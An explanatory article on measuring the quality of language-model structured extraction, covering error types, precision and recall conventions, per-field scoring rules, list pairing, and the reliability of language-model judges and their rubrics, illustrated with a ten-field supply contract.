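# Using a language model to judge extraction quality, and whether a model's reported confidence predicts it

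## What extraction quality means and how it is measured

Structured extraction turns a document, such as an invoice, a contract or a doctor's letter, into a record with a fixed form. A schema lists the record's fields, gives the type of each (such as a date, a number or text) and specifies how they nest. The record is usually in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read directly. Language models now do much of this work because they can handle free prose that fixed rules can't. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables for less than €1,900, using rules for the simple sections and Google's Gemini models for the harder ones.

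Nobody rereads 300,720 summaries to check the tables extracted from them, and a wrong dose in a table looks just like a right one. One alternative is to have a second language model, the judge, score the output of the first, the extractor. Another is to have the extractor report its confidence in its own output. Neither is much use without a definition of quality that can be counted.

### A contract with ten fields

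Take a supply contract and a schema of ten fields. The contract gives a value for eight of them and has nothing on the other two. An extractor returns this record:

| Field | In the contract | In the record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Acme Corporation | Acme Corp. | right |
| Customer | Birch Logistics Ltd | Birch Logistics Ltd | right |
| Start date | 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 | right |
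| Term | 24 months | 24 months | right |
| Governing law | England and Wales | England and Wales | right |
| Annual fee | EUR 48,000 | EUR 84,000 | wrong value |
| Notice period | 90 days | null | omission |
| Liability cap | EUR 500,000 | null | omission |
| Renewal | (nothing) | automatic, 12 months | invented value |
| Late-payment interest | (nothing) | null | rightly empty |

The second column shows what people would write in the reference, the answer key they make or check by hand (many papers call it gold labels). "Null" means the extractor returned the field and marked it as empty.

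The table shows three kinds of error. An omission is a value that is in the document but missing from the record. An invented value, or hallucination, has no support in the document. A wrong value differs from the one the document gives for that field. A fourth kind, malformed output, is text that breaks the JSON syntax or departs from the schema, and the table has no example of it.

Malformed output is the easiest extraction error to catch, because a program can test for it, and it has become rare on schemas of modest size. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 text records. Output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but even the model with the most accurate values, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0% of them exactly right. But on a very large schema of 369 fields, *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues,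 2026) got no valid output from any of six leading models.

Some malformed output still parses. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a cold-spray coating dataset extracted from articles with the help of a language model, the model sometimes renamed a field, writing "Laser_PWR_Value" for "Laser_Power_Value". It also dropped fields. Unlike a null, a dropped field is ambiguous, because the model may have omitted a field that should have been null or missed a value that was in the article.

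Schwethelm and colleagues give real examples of the other three kinds, which medical doctors found by reading extractions side by side with the source. One omission was a list of home medications that lacked the sliding-scale insulin plainly included in the note. One wrong value was a single dose of furosemide, a diuretic, recorded as a daily prescription with no end date. The doctors classed a third error as a fabrication because "Stents x2" became "Coronary Artery Stents", although the note did not give the stents' location. The stents themselves were real, so another scorer might well have called this a wrong value. With a fixed schema, the two kinds are easy to tell apart, since an error is a wrong value if the document has an answer for the field and an invention if it doesn't. The distinction is less clear for open-ended lists of findings or diagnoses.

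Omissions were far more common than fabrications in that study, although hallucination is the usual worry. Among 13,744 judged items, the doctors recorded 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes, 42 altered meanings and only 14 fabrications. Other models and kinds of document can produce a different mix. *ArticleMiner* (2026), a system that builds knowledge graphs from scientific articles, was run with Anthropic's Sonnet model on several sets of tables. Omissions made up 92.1% of its errors on one set, while over-extraction (values with no match in the reference) made up 57.0% and 59.9% on two others. Such shares need to be reported with totals, because a higher share of omissions can mean fewer omissions. The 92.1% was of 1,721 errors, or about 1,585 omissions. Simpler prompting on the same data had a lower share, 75.5%, but of 2,697 errors, or about 2,036 omissions.

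### Precision, recall, F1 and field accuracy

The contract record contains seven values, of which five are right. Precision is the share of extracted values that are right:

precision = 5/7 = 71%

The contract itself contains eight values, and the record has five of them. Recall is the share of the values to be found that the extractor got right:

recall = 5/8 = 62.5%

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one when they diverge. It simplifies to twice the number of right values over the sum of the two denominators:

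F1 = (2 × 5) / (7 + 8) = 67%

Field accuracy goes through the schema field by field and also gives credit for the interest field, which the extractor rightly left empty:

field accuracy = (5 + 1) / 10 = 60%

Faithfulness and coverage are counterparts of precision and recall that are measured against the document. Faithfulness is the share of the extractor's output that the document supports, and coverage is the share of the information it should have returned that it did return. An extractor that fills in only the easy fields will score high on faithfulness and low on coverage, but a single number such as F1 doesn't show which of the two is low.

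These formulas look settled, but papers apply them differently, and the trouble comes from the wrong fee. In the usual vocabulary a right value is a true positive, a value that should not be in the record is a false positive, and a value that should be there and is not is a false negative. EUR 84,000 is arguably both of the latter, since a false figure is present and the true one is absent. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, count it both ways, as the calculation above does: an unmatched prediction lowers precision, and an unmatched reference value lowers recall. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, who extracted study details from old toxicology reports at Bayer and Roche, count a wrong value only as a false positive. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig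 (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, working on documents for the German central bank, count it only as a false negative. The same contract record then gets three sets of scores:

| Convention | Wrong value counts as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | false positive and false negative | 5/7 = 71% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 67% |
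| Vieira-Vieira and colleagues | false positive | 5/7 = 71% | 5/7 = 71% | 71% |
| Hamotskyi and colleagues | false negative | 5/6 = 83% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 71% |

A precision of 83% against 71% could pass for a better extractor, and here it is one and the same record.

The definition of "accuracy" also varies. Schwethelm and colleagues exclude fields that were correctly left empty because, they say, "correctly not extracted" has no meaning when the task is to list everything in a note. They divide the number of correct items by the number of extracted items plus omissions, which would give 5/9, or 56%, for the contract. Whether accuracy is measured by item or by patient case matters even more. For past medical history, they report 95.2% by item but 72.8% by patient case, because one disputed item is enough to make a long list count as wrong.

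### Why string comparison fails

These scores assume that "Acme Corp." is a correct answer. A program that compares strings character by character would reject it, leaving four correct values instead of five. Precision would fall to 57% and recall to 50%, even though the extraction was the same.

Exact matching often marks a correct value wrong because it is worded differently from the reference. Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, give the examples of an extractor writing the drug's full name, "dexamethasone", where the reference had "dex", and of "Hepatic carcinoma" for "Liver cancer". Singh and colleagues concede that their exact-match score penalises "USA" against "United States", so some of the 17% that their best model missed is probably due to differences in wording. The problem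 is worst for free text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the reference had a value for the description of a patient's pain 12 times, and the extractor often filled in that field but never matched the reference string.

Looser matching is of limited help. A common method counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1 to give a similarity score. "Acme Corp." and "Acme Corporation" are 56% similar, while "EUR 48,000" and "EUR 84,000" are 80% similar, so any threshold low enough to accept the right name also accepts the wrong fee.

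People easily recognize both cases, but human review is slow and expensive. A language model can apply much the same knowledge of abbreviations and synonyms at scale, so it is used as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and studied it systematically for the first time, using open-ended chat answers rather than extracted records. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

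### Judging with and without a reference

A judge can work from two different sets of materials. With a reference, it receives the extracted value and the answer key's value and decides whether they mean the same thing. In the contract example, it would compare "EUR 84,000" with "EUR 48,000" without needing the contract. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues use this method. Their judge also gets a description of the field, and returns "Correct", "Partially Correct" or "Incorrect", with further labels for cases where one side is empty. A program then calculates precision and recall from the labels. A partial match, such as "Oral" where the reference has "Oral Gavage" (dosing through a tube into the stomach), counts as a true positive, so the scores are slightly higher than a strict reader would give.

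Creating a reference answer key by hand is slow. A specialist at Bayer needed about 86 hours to fill in 44 fields for 205 studies, or about 25 minutes per study, compared with 1.6 minutes for the extraction pipeline. The answer key can also include information that isn't in the document. Bayer's curators filled some gaps from internal company records, so an extractor that read only the report could never match them fully.

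Without a reference, the judge receives the document and the record and decides whether the document supports each value. It would have to find the fee clause in the contract and read the figure. This is the only option for documents that nobody has labelled, which in practice means most documents. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, show how much a judge's results can differ from those of a string search. They generated social-work notes from structured records and then checked whether each value in a record appeared in its note. A word search found 68.7% of the concrete facts and 41.3% of the softer ones. A judge labelled 81.3% of facts as grounded in the note and 3.8% as contradicted by it. Paraphrase must account for much of that gap, though a lenient judge would also widen it.

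A judge may be too lenient. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, showing the answers to each question in two orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was grading misled it. Ten questions and a model from 2023 are too little evidence to draw conclusions about current judges. But a judge checking the fee in the contract without a reference could be misled in the same way, because the first figure it sees may be the extractor's.

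### Two questions and two measures

Evidence that a second model can score the record doesn't show that the first model's confidence drops where its values are wrong, or vice versa. A judge may catch the wrong fee even though the extractor reported 99% confidence in it. An extractor may also report lower confidence in its wrong values while every available judge accepts them.

The question about judges is one of agreement with people, and raw agreement misleads when most values are right. Suppose that 95% of the values in a batch are correct. A judge that accepts everything will agree with a human checker 95% of the time and catch no errors at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

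kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Tan and colleagues drew 100 pairs of predicted and reference values, balanced across the judge's four possible verdicts, so that chance agreement was about 25%. Two human annotators gave the same verdict on 93% of the pairs, for a kappa of (0.93 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.91. Where the annotators agreed, the judge matched them 85% of the time, for a kappa of (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80. The second figure somewhat overstates the judge's agreement with people because it leaves out the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. Kappa also gives the same weight to accepting a wrong value as to rejecting a right one. For this reason, a practitioner's guide, *Evaluating the Effectiveness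 of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, recommends yes-or-no verdicts and plain error rates, because someone running a system wants to know what share of the bad outputs the judge catches.

The question about confidence is whether it ranks right values above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right value has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right value outranks every wrong one.

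Suppose the extractor reports confidences of 95, 90, 90, 85 and 70% for its five right values, 80% for the wrong fee and 60% for the invented renewal clause. Pairing each right value with each bad one gives ten pairs. The right value has the higher confidence in every pair except the one that compares 70% with the fee's 80%, so AUROC is 9/10 = 0.9. Halving all seven numbers would leave it at 0.9, because AUROC depends only on their order. Whether values reported at 80% are right four times in five is a separate property, called calibration. The two omissions do not enter the calculation unless the extractor also reports a confidence for the fields it leaves empty.

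## Choosing how each field is scored

A person filled in the "Outcome" column for the contract record. For thousands of records, a program or a language model judge has to fill it in, and the better choice depends on the field. A program can compare two dates or two amounts once both are in the same format, but it can't match "Acme Corp." with "Acme Corporation" unless someone has listed both as names for the same company.

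A rule is the better option where it works, because it costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time, and makes clear why a value failed. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026), which describes a scoring library for JSON, argues against judges because they cost money, their verdicts vary from run to run and are hard to audit, and someone has to prompt and validate them first. The argument is weaker for free text, where a rule may consistently make the same mistake.

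Some teams give a judge work that a program would do better. *HYVE* (2026), on preparing machine data for language models, prints the prompt for a GPT-4.1 judge that reads a whole record alongside the reference and returns one score from 1 to 5. The judge must trim the spaces from strings and check that they match exactly, which one line of code could do. It must also ignore any field that the reference lacks, so an invented field doesn't lower the score.

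### A metric for each field

Ferguson and colleagues write the choice into the schema. In their *ExtractBench*, each field has an annotation that names its metric. A program then walks through the schema, the reference and the extracted record together and applies the named metric at each field. These are the ready-made options:

| Metric | How it compares | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Character by character | Identifiers, codes |
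| Case-insensitive string | The same, ignoring capitals | Categories, status labels |
| Fuzzy string | Edit-distance similarity of at least 0.8 | Text with typos |
| Semantic string | A judge scores equivalence; 0.7 passes | Free text |
| Exact number | Equal values | Counts |
| Number with tolerance | Within 0.1% | Amounts |
| Exact true/false | Same value | Flags |
| List of objects | A judge pairs the items first | Tables, line items |

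The judge metric also takes written instructions, such as to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent, so a lawyer or accountant can decide what counts as correct without changing the code.

On the contract, the fuzzy metric with a threshold of 0.8 would narrowly pass the wrong fee and fail the right supplier. The tolerance metric easily rejects the wrong fee, since 0.1% of EUR 48,000 is only EUR 48, but on a loan of EUR 100 million it would accept an error of EUR 100,000. Tolerance makes sense where a document rounds its figures. Exact comparison is safer for an amount that the extractor should copy.

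Rules can also handle some variation in wording. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), at the document-processing company LlamaIndex, built a separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, that scores without a judge. Its answer key can list several acceptable readings of a field, and the program accepts any of them. Some fields can also have their own exceptions. For example, phone numbers match on their last ten digits, and a blank checkbox may count as either "false" or null. The program tries these exceptions only after an exact match fails, so they can turn a mismatch into a match but not the reverse. However, someone has to foresee each variant. Without such an exception, the program treats the text "1,000" and the number 1000 as different.

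### Filled, null and missing

Some errors can be found without comparing values. Ferguson and colleagues mark each field as filled, explicitly null, or missing from the output. Comparing these states between the reference and the record identifies omissions and inventions. The contract's renewal clause is therefore an invention whatever its wording, so no judge needs to read it.

A combined score can hide the difference between omissions and invented values. Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as null and count every single-value field in both precision and recall. The contract record has six right outcomes in ten, so it would score 60% on both. Under this convention, precision and recall are always equal on a schema without lists. They differ only when the extractor drops rows, which lowers recall, or adds them, which lowers precision. That suits a benchmark designed partly to catch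 truncated lists, but for the contract it is more useful to know that there were two omissions, one invented value and one wrong value.

How much each kind of error should weigh depends on what happens to the record next. A payment system, for example, would probably stop at an empty fee but might pay a wrong one. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), which tested models on 995 synthetic messages, weighs errors in two ways, each for a plausible reason. Its version of F1, which makes up half of the score used to rank models, puts a quarter of its weight on having the right fields and three quarters on the values, because a wrong value can silently corrupt later processing. When comparing prompts, however, it gives a missing value two penalty points and a deviating value one, because someone has to fill the gap later.

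### Scoring lists

Lists need an extra step, because a program can't compare two rows until it knows which rows belong together. Suppose the contract has an annex of three deliveries, and the extractor misses the first:

| Item | Site | Product | Quantity | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | Leeds | pallets | 200 | EUR 12 |
| Reference B | Leeds | crates | 150 | EUR 9 |
| Reference C | York | pallets | 80 | EUR 12 |
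| Extracted 1 | Leeds | crates | 150 | EUR 9 |
| Extracted 2 | York | pallets | 80 | EUR 12 |

In the method of Ferguson and colleagues, a judge receives the extracted and reference lists, the schema for one item and the scoring criteria for its fields. It returns the matched pairs, the reference items that the extractor missed, and the spurious items that match nothing. These sets give precision and recall for the whole list. A program then scores each field in the matched pairs with that field's own metric. If an item contains another list, the process repeats for that list. Very long lists go to the judge in batches.

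Here, the judge should pair 1 with B and 2 with C, and report A as missed. The table shows what happens if it doesn't:

| Pairing | Precision of the list | Recall of the list | Fields right within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with B, 2 with C | 2/2 | 2/3 | 8/8 |
| 1 with A, 2 with C | 2/2 | 2/3 | 5/8 |
| 1 with A, 2 with B | 2/2 | 2/3 | 1/8 |

One bad link creates three errors that the extractor never made. If each delivery also had a list of dates, those dates would be compared with the wrong delivery too. The scores for the list as a whole don't change, so the bad link can't be detected from them. A program that pairs rows by position also produces the last line of the table, because a single dropped row shifts all the rows after it.

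A rule can also do the pairing. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard method for one-to-one assignment, and here it finds the pairing with the fewest differing fields in total. Extracted row 1 differs from A in three fields, from B in none and from C in four. Row 2 differs from A in two, from B in four and from C in none. The algorithm therefore correctly pairs row 1 with B and row 2 with C, with no differing fields. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for forms, uses this method so that models don't lose marks for reading rows in a different order. Zhang and colleagues use it too, as does Drchal.

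This method depends on how cells are compared, so if the extractor has paraphrased most of a row, exact matching can leave the algorithm with too few matching cells to pair it correctly. It also favours the extractor, since it always picks the pairing with the fewest apparent errors. A sensible compromise is to let the algorithm pair rows by their dates, amounts and codes, and to use a judge only for the wording within each pair.

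Scoring a list also requires deciding in advance whether order matters and how to handle arbitrary numbering. The order of deliveries is irrelevant, but the order of approval steps may be part of the answer. Drchal's library has a setting for this on each list. In Drchal's example of a staff chart, the reference numbers the people from 1 to 6 and the extractor numbers them from 90 to 94. The mentoring relationships refer to people by number, so a plain comparison marks them all wrong. The library therefore works out which number stands for which person before comparing the relationships.

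### Valid output and correct content

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models on 35 PDFs with 2,076 pages and 12,867 values in the answer key. The documents were company financial reports, credit agreements, research papers, CVs and sports results. Annotators spent 67.9 hours on the answer key, including 56.1 hours on seven financial reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. The paper doesn't report whether Gemini's verdicts were checked against people's, or how closely the annotators agreed with each other.

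The six models made 210 attempts. Of these, 107 (51%) produced valid output, but only 4.6% of fields passed. The scores below date from early 2026, and the fourth column leaves out the financial reports, where every model failed:

| Model | Valid records of 35 | Fields passed, all documents | Fields passed, without financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 6.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 5.5% | 33.6% |
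| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 5.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 4.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 2.5% | 15.1% |

The 4.6% is a poor measure of how well these models read, because an invalid record scores zero on every field and the financial reports alone account for 84% of the fields. Of the 103 invalid attempts, 31 failed because of a stray comma, which a more forgiving parser could ignore. Another 20 failed because Anthropic's interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. Valid output fell to 37% with the providers' own modes for enforcing a schema, partly because the interfaces rejected some of the schemas.

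The paper reports an accuracy of 72.9% for valid records, which is hard to reconcile with its other tables. The 107 valid records contain 1,874 scored fields, of which 844 (45%) passed. The 72.9% must come from another way of counting, which the paper doesn't explain.

The sports results show the widest gap between valid and correct, with 90% of outputs valid and 12.5% of fields passing. Ferguson and colleagues attribute this to the list scoring, which penalised differences in structure even where the individual values were largely right. The metric therefore accounts for part of the gap, so the gap overstates how often models misread documents.

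Later results look much better, although they come from different documents and a different scoring method. Zhang and colleagues ran 14 systems on 370 documents in June and July 2026. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, reached an average F1 of 93.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, reached 87.1%. Codex scored 95.4% on dense documents, a group that includes 35 documents with schemas of more than 150 fields. It couldn't have scored that high if it had failed on all 35, so at least one system can evidently now handle some very large schemas.

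Long documents were still a problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash, working in a single call, scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but only 27.9% on those of more than 50, mainly because it dropped whole rows. LlamaIndex's own product scored highest overall, at 95.6%. The company also built part of the answer key from values that several extraction systems agreed on, which may favour systems that make similar mistakes.

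### Evidence on judges for tables and search queries

Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, compared language-model judges with rule-based metrics for scoring tables extracted from PDFs. They placed real tables from scientific papers in synthetic pages and ran 21 extraction tools on them. Three people each rated the same 518 pairs of original and extracted tables from 0 to 10. Eight language models and several rule-based metrics that measure similarity of structure and text also scored the pairs.

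The best rule-based metric had a correlation of 0.70 with the average human rating. Gemma-4-31b-it, an open-weight model from Google, reached 0.93, and even the weakest language-model judge reached 0.76. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Gemma, at 0.94, but it had generated the hints about possible errors that the human raters saw. Gemma cost $0.18 per 1,000 pairs, against $7.60 for Claude. The judges' advantage didn't depend much on the prompt. Of 24 combinations of judge and prompt, 23 beat the best rule-based metric.

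The rules failed because the size of a difference in text is a poor guide to its importance. Extracting 1.12 as 112 drops only one character but makes the value 100 times too large, while writing a Greek letter as a typesetting command adds several characters without changing the meaning.

But none of these rules used a schema. With a declared number field, an exact comparison would catch the lost decimal point every time. The study supports using judges for tables whose layout isn't known in advance, but it doesn't show that they beat rules on typed fields. The leading judges also agreed with one another more closely (0.93 to 0.95) than the human raters did (0.81 to 0.91). Horn and Keuper read this as a sign of shared habits, so a second judge's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

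Another choice is the form of the verdict, and Baysan, Uysal and colleagues (2025) used three in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. Most of the team works at sahibinden.com, a Turkish classified-ads site that turns search queries into JSON records of categories, filters and locations. They ran 66 queries through two parsers, one based on rules and one on a language model, and had Gemini 1.5 models judge the output. Pointwise judging scored each record from 0 to 4, pairwise judging picked the better of two records for the same query, and pass/fail judging accepted or rejected a single record.

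For the model-based parser, pointwise scores from the smaller Gemini model had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human scores when the prompt contained worked examples. Adding the correct record to the prompt raised this to 0.90, a larger gain than any other change to the pointwise prompt produced for that judge and parser. Without the correct record, the judge had trouble with errors such as a parser filing "golf" under sports when the user wanted a Volkswagen.

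Pairwise judging with a basic prompt agreed with people on 77% of queries. Adding 24 worked examples raised agreement to 88%, but it fell to 83% when one parser's output always came first. Pass/fail judging started at 74% agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Using separate prompts and examples for each category of query raised agreement to 94% and kappa to 0.86.

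These final figures are probably too high, because the team refined its prompts by studying the judge's mistakes on the same 66 queries. On a larger set of 600, agreement in the vehicle-parts category was only 40% at first and rose to 94% after the team rewrote the examples. The labels for that larger set also began as a judge's output, which people then corrected.

A pairwise verdict can help someone choose between two extractors, but it doesn't show whether either record is right. If the fee in a contract record is wrong, a pass/fail verdict on the whole record rejects it without identifying the fee. A pass/fail verdict on each field does identify the error, and a program can count the verdicts.

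### Rules for the contract

For each field of the contract, the program first compares the states. Where both sides have a value, it applies the rule below:

| Field | Scoring rule | Example of an error and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Exact match, then a judge with the reference | The judge accepts a sister company, and a payment goes to the wrong firm |
| Customer | Exact match, then a judge with the reference | The judge accepts a parent company, and the invoice goes to a firm that owes nothing |
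| Start date | Convert to year-month-day, then exact match | The program reads 01/03/2026 as 3 January and rejects a right date |
| Term | Convert to months, then exact number | "Two years" fails if the program can't read number words |
| Governing law | Exact match against a closed list | "English law" fails until someone adds it to the list |
| Annual fee | Exact number and exact currency | "48k" fails, and a reviewer loses a minute |
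| Notice period | Exact number and exact unit | If the program counts a month as 30 days, "three months" passes as "90 days" and someone may miss a deadline |
| Liability cap | Exact number and currency, or a judge if the cap is a formula | The judge passes "annual fees" for "fees paid to date", and the company misjudges its exposure |
| Renewal | A judge with the reference | The judge passes "automatic" for "by agreement", and nobody plans for the contract to end |
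| Late-payment interest | Exact number and exact basis | Without the basis, "8% a year" passes for "8% above base rate", and the company charges too little |

Four of this record's ten fields can be scored from their states alone: two omissions, one invention and one field that is correctly empty. Five more, including the wrong fee, can be scored by exact comparison. Only "Acme Corp." needs a judge, so scoring the whole record takes one judge call.

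The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people find them. When a strict rule is wrong, it has usually rejected a correct value. That rejection shows up in the error list, where a reviewer can add the missing variant and fix the problem for every later record. When a judge or a loose rule accepts a wrong value, the value goes into the data marked as a pass, and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

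## Writing the rubric and deciding what the judge sees

In the contract record, only the value "Acme Corp." needed a judge. Whoever writes the judge's prompt has to decide what the judge scores, on which scale and by what written criteria, and what it reads along with the value. Few studies have tested these choices on extraction. Most of the evidence comes from judges of summaries, dialogues, essays and chatbot answers, where quality is more a matter of degree than it is for a start date or a fee.

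### Unit and scale

A judge can score a whole record, one field, or one claim within a field. Scoring the whole record takes a single call, but if each of ten fields is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 60% of records will pass. A verdict on each field is more useful, and free text may need a verdict on each claim. "Renews automatically for 12 months unless either party gives 90 days' notice" contains three claims, and a single verdict on the sentence can't show that only the notice period is wrong.

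Small units may also be easier to judge. *DTScribe* (2026), on generating models for digital twins (software counterparts of physical systems), suggests that judges are more accurate when they check whether a text supports one statement than when they give a quality score that combines several criteria. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for its results but didn't test it.

For a single field, yes or no is usually enough. Wider scales are meant to capture finer distinctions, such as between an incomplete renewal clause and a wrong one. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. It compared the average human score with the average model score using intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores are identical, not just in the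 same order. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

This is weak evidence for preferring the 0–5 scale. The average gap between human and model scores was 11.1% of the range on the 0–5 scale and 12.2% on 0–10. The 0–10 scale did best on open-ended chat answers, and 0–100 did best on sentence similarity. The kind of task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity but 0.517 for chat answers. All raters could give fractions, so the study compares ranges of numbers and doesn't show how many levels a scale should have. It does show that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. When the smallest model, Mistral 7B, scored the chat answers on all three scales, its three sets of scores agreed at only 0.479.

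Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did vary the number of levels. Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of a text from the behaviour of a judge's prompt:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The quality of the text, θ, is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which sets how sharply it separates good texts from bad, and its own thresholds, where βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more has a 50% chance. Choi and colleagues fitted this statistical model to four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and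 0.7 is the usual minimum.

On three criteria for dialogue, reliability across seven models ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with a 3-point scale, from 0.90 to 0.95 with a 5-point scale and from 0.81 to 0.97 with a 7-point scale. Five levels therefore separated the texts better than three, but seven didn't consistently improve on five. These figures come only from the judges' scores, so they don't show that people would give the same scores. A yes-or-no criterion, whether a reply was understandable, had the lowest reliability of all the dialogue criteria, at 0.34 to 0.53, possibly because nearly every reply was understandable and a yes-or-no score could hardly distinguish between them.

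Extraction is different because an extracted fee of EUR 48,000 is either right or wrong, so a finer scale would reveal nothing more. A graded scale makes sense only where partial credit has a definite meaning, such as "right drug, route missing", and then a third label is enough.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much harder graded verdicts are than yes-or-no ones. Three low-priced models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged 5,003 human-labelled pairs of a text and a criterion. The texts came from seven public benchmarks and formed nine test sets. The models matched the human label 70 to 80% of the time on the two yes-or-no sets and 14 to 72% of the time on the seven graded ones. This gap overstates the difference in difficulty because guessing succeeds more often with two options than with five.

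### Describing the levels

Without written descriptions, each judge has to supply its own standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had this problem when they built a benchmark of clinical notes with known errors and needed to grade the loss of each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models grading without a rubric agreed at a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66.

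The graders and the facts changed along with the rubric. The first pair of graders were successive models from one family and graded 171 facts, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683. Models from one family would normally agree more than models from two, so the change of graders probably made the improvement smaller. The change of facts could have raised or lowered agreement. When Fox and colleagues compared one family's grades with and without the rubric, kappa was 0.39, which means the rubric changed many grades, generally making them more severe. A clinician with no part in the study then applied the rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades. The clinician's grades matched nine of the existing ones and were one grade off on the other three.

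Contract extraction needs the same kind of rubric if some errors should count more than others. An error could be critical if it would make someone pay the wrong amount or miss a deadline, and minor if it only makes the record harder to search.

Each level needs its own description, and a scale has too many levels if nobody can write down what separates two of them. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) documents a Korean writing rubric that, for some criteria, describes only the two ends of a five-point span. Two graders could both follow it and still mean different things by a 3. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, described all eleven levels of a 0-to-10 scale. But the evidence "clearly supports" a decision at 8 and "strongly supports" it at 9, and few readers could apply that difference consistently.

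Even full descriptions can leave out what the human raters knew. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their judges the criteria for a set of essays by English learners. Human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, but none of the three language-model judges put more than 4.2% there. Luna's ratings were 1.28 levels too low on average and matched the human label 14% of the time, while a single human rater matched the others 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. That can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity's Decider, a model trained to return probabilities over fixed answers, used the same criteria and matched the human label 51% of the time.

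A complete rubric helps only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Zheng and colleagues, tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations. The conversation and the answer stayed the same, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for answers written by Google's Gemma, and 32.2% for answers written by Meta's Llama. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the manual check may have missed a few faulty reversals, but they can't explain a shortfall of that size.

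Rewording a prompt in ways that should make no difference can also change the scores. Choi and colleagues measured how much a judge's behaviour varied across the four versions of a prompt by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, and counted a ratio below 0.10 as stable. For the factual consistency of summaries, the ratio was 0.05 for GPT-4o but 0.92 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. None of the seven models was both stable and reliable on every criterion.

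More detailed instructions usually reduced variation in scores. For GPT-4o's scores on how natural a dialogue sounded, variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the model also had to reason before scoring. Reasoning first reduced variation on four of five criteria for Llama 4 Maverick and for the larger of two Qwen models, but increased it on all five for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the smaller Qwen. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) instead turns the rubric into a locked scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of the scores. Reordering or paraphrasing the rubric generally shifted these scores less than those of methods that work from the raw text.

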